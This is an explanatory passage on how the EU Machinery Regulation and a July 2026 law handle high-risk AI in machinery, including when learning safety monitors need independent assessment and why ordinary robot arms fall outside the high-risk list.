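The regulation requires an independent assessment of safety components that use machine learning, have self-evolving behaviour and perform a safety function. A monitor like Safe-Guard could need this assessment if a manufacturer relied on it to protect people. Zhong and colleagues' shield would not, because it does not learn.

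In July 2026, the European Union adopted a law that moves the main requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to write these more detailed rules so that they apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover subjects such as risk management, training data and human oversight. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, until then, the regulation's existing safety requirements apply to machines that contain AI.

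The rules for high-risk AI may affect few machines at first. According to a British government memorandum reproduced in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if it serves as a safety component, which includes AI whose failure could endanger people, and the machine belongs to a category that the regulation lists for outside assessment. Ordinary robot arms are not on that list. A WAM could therefore control every movement of an arm without counting as high-risk, as long as conventional equipment performs the safety functions.
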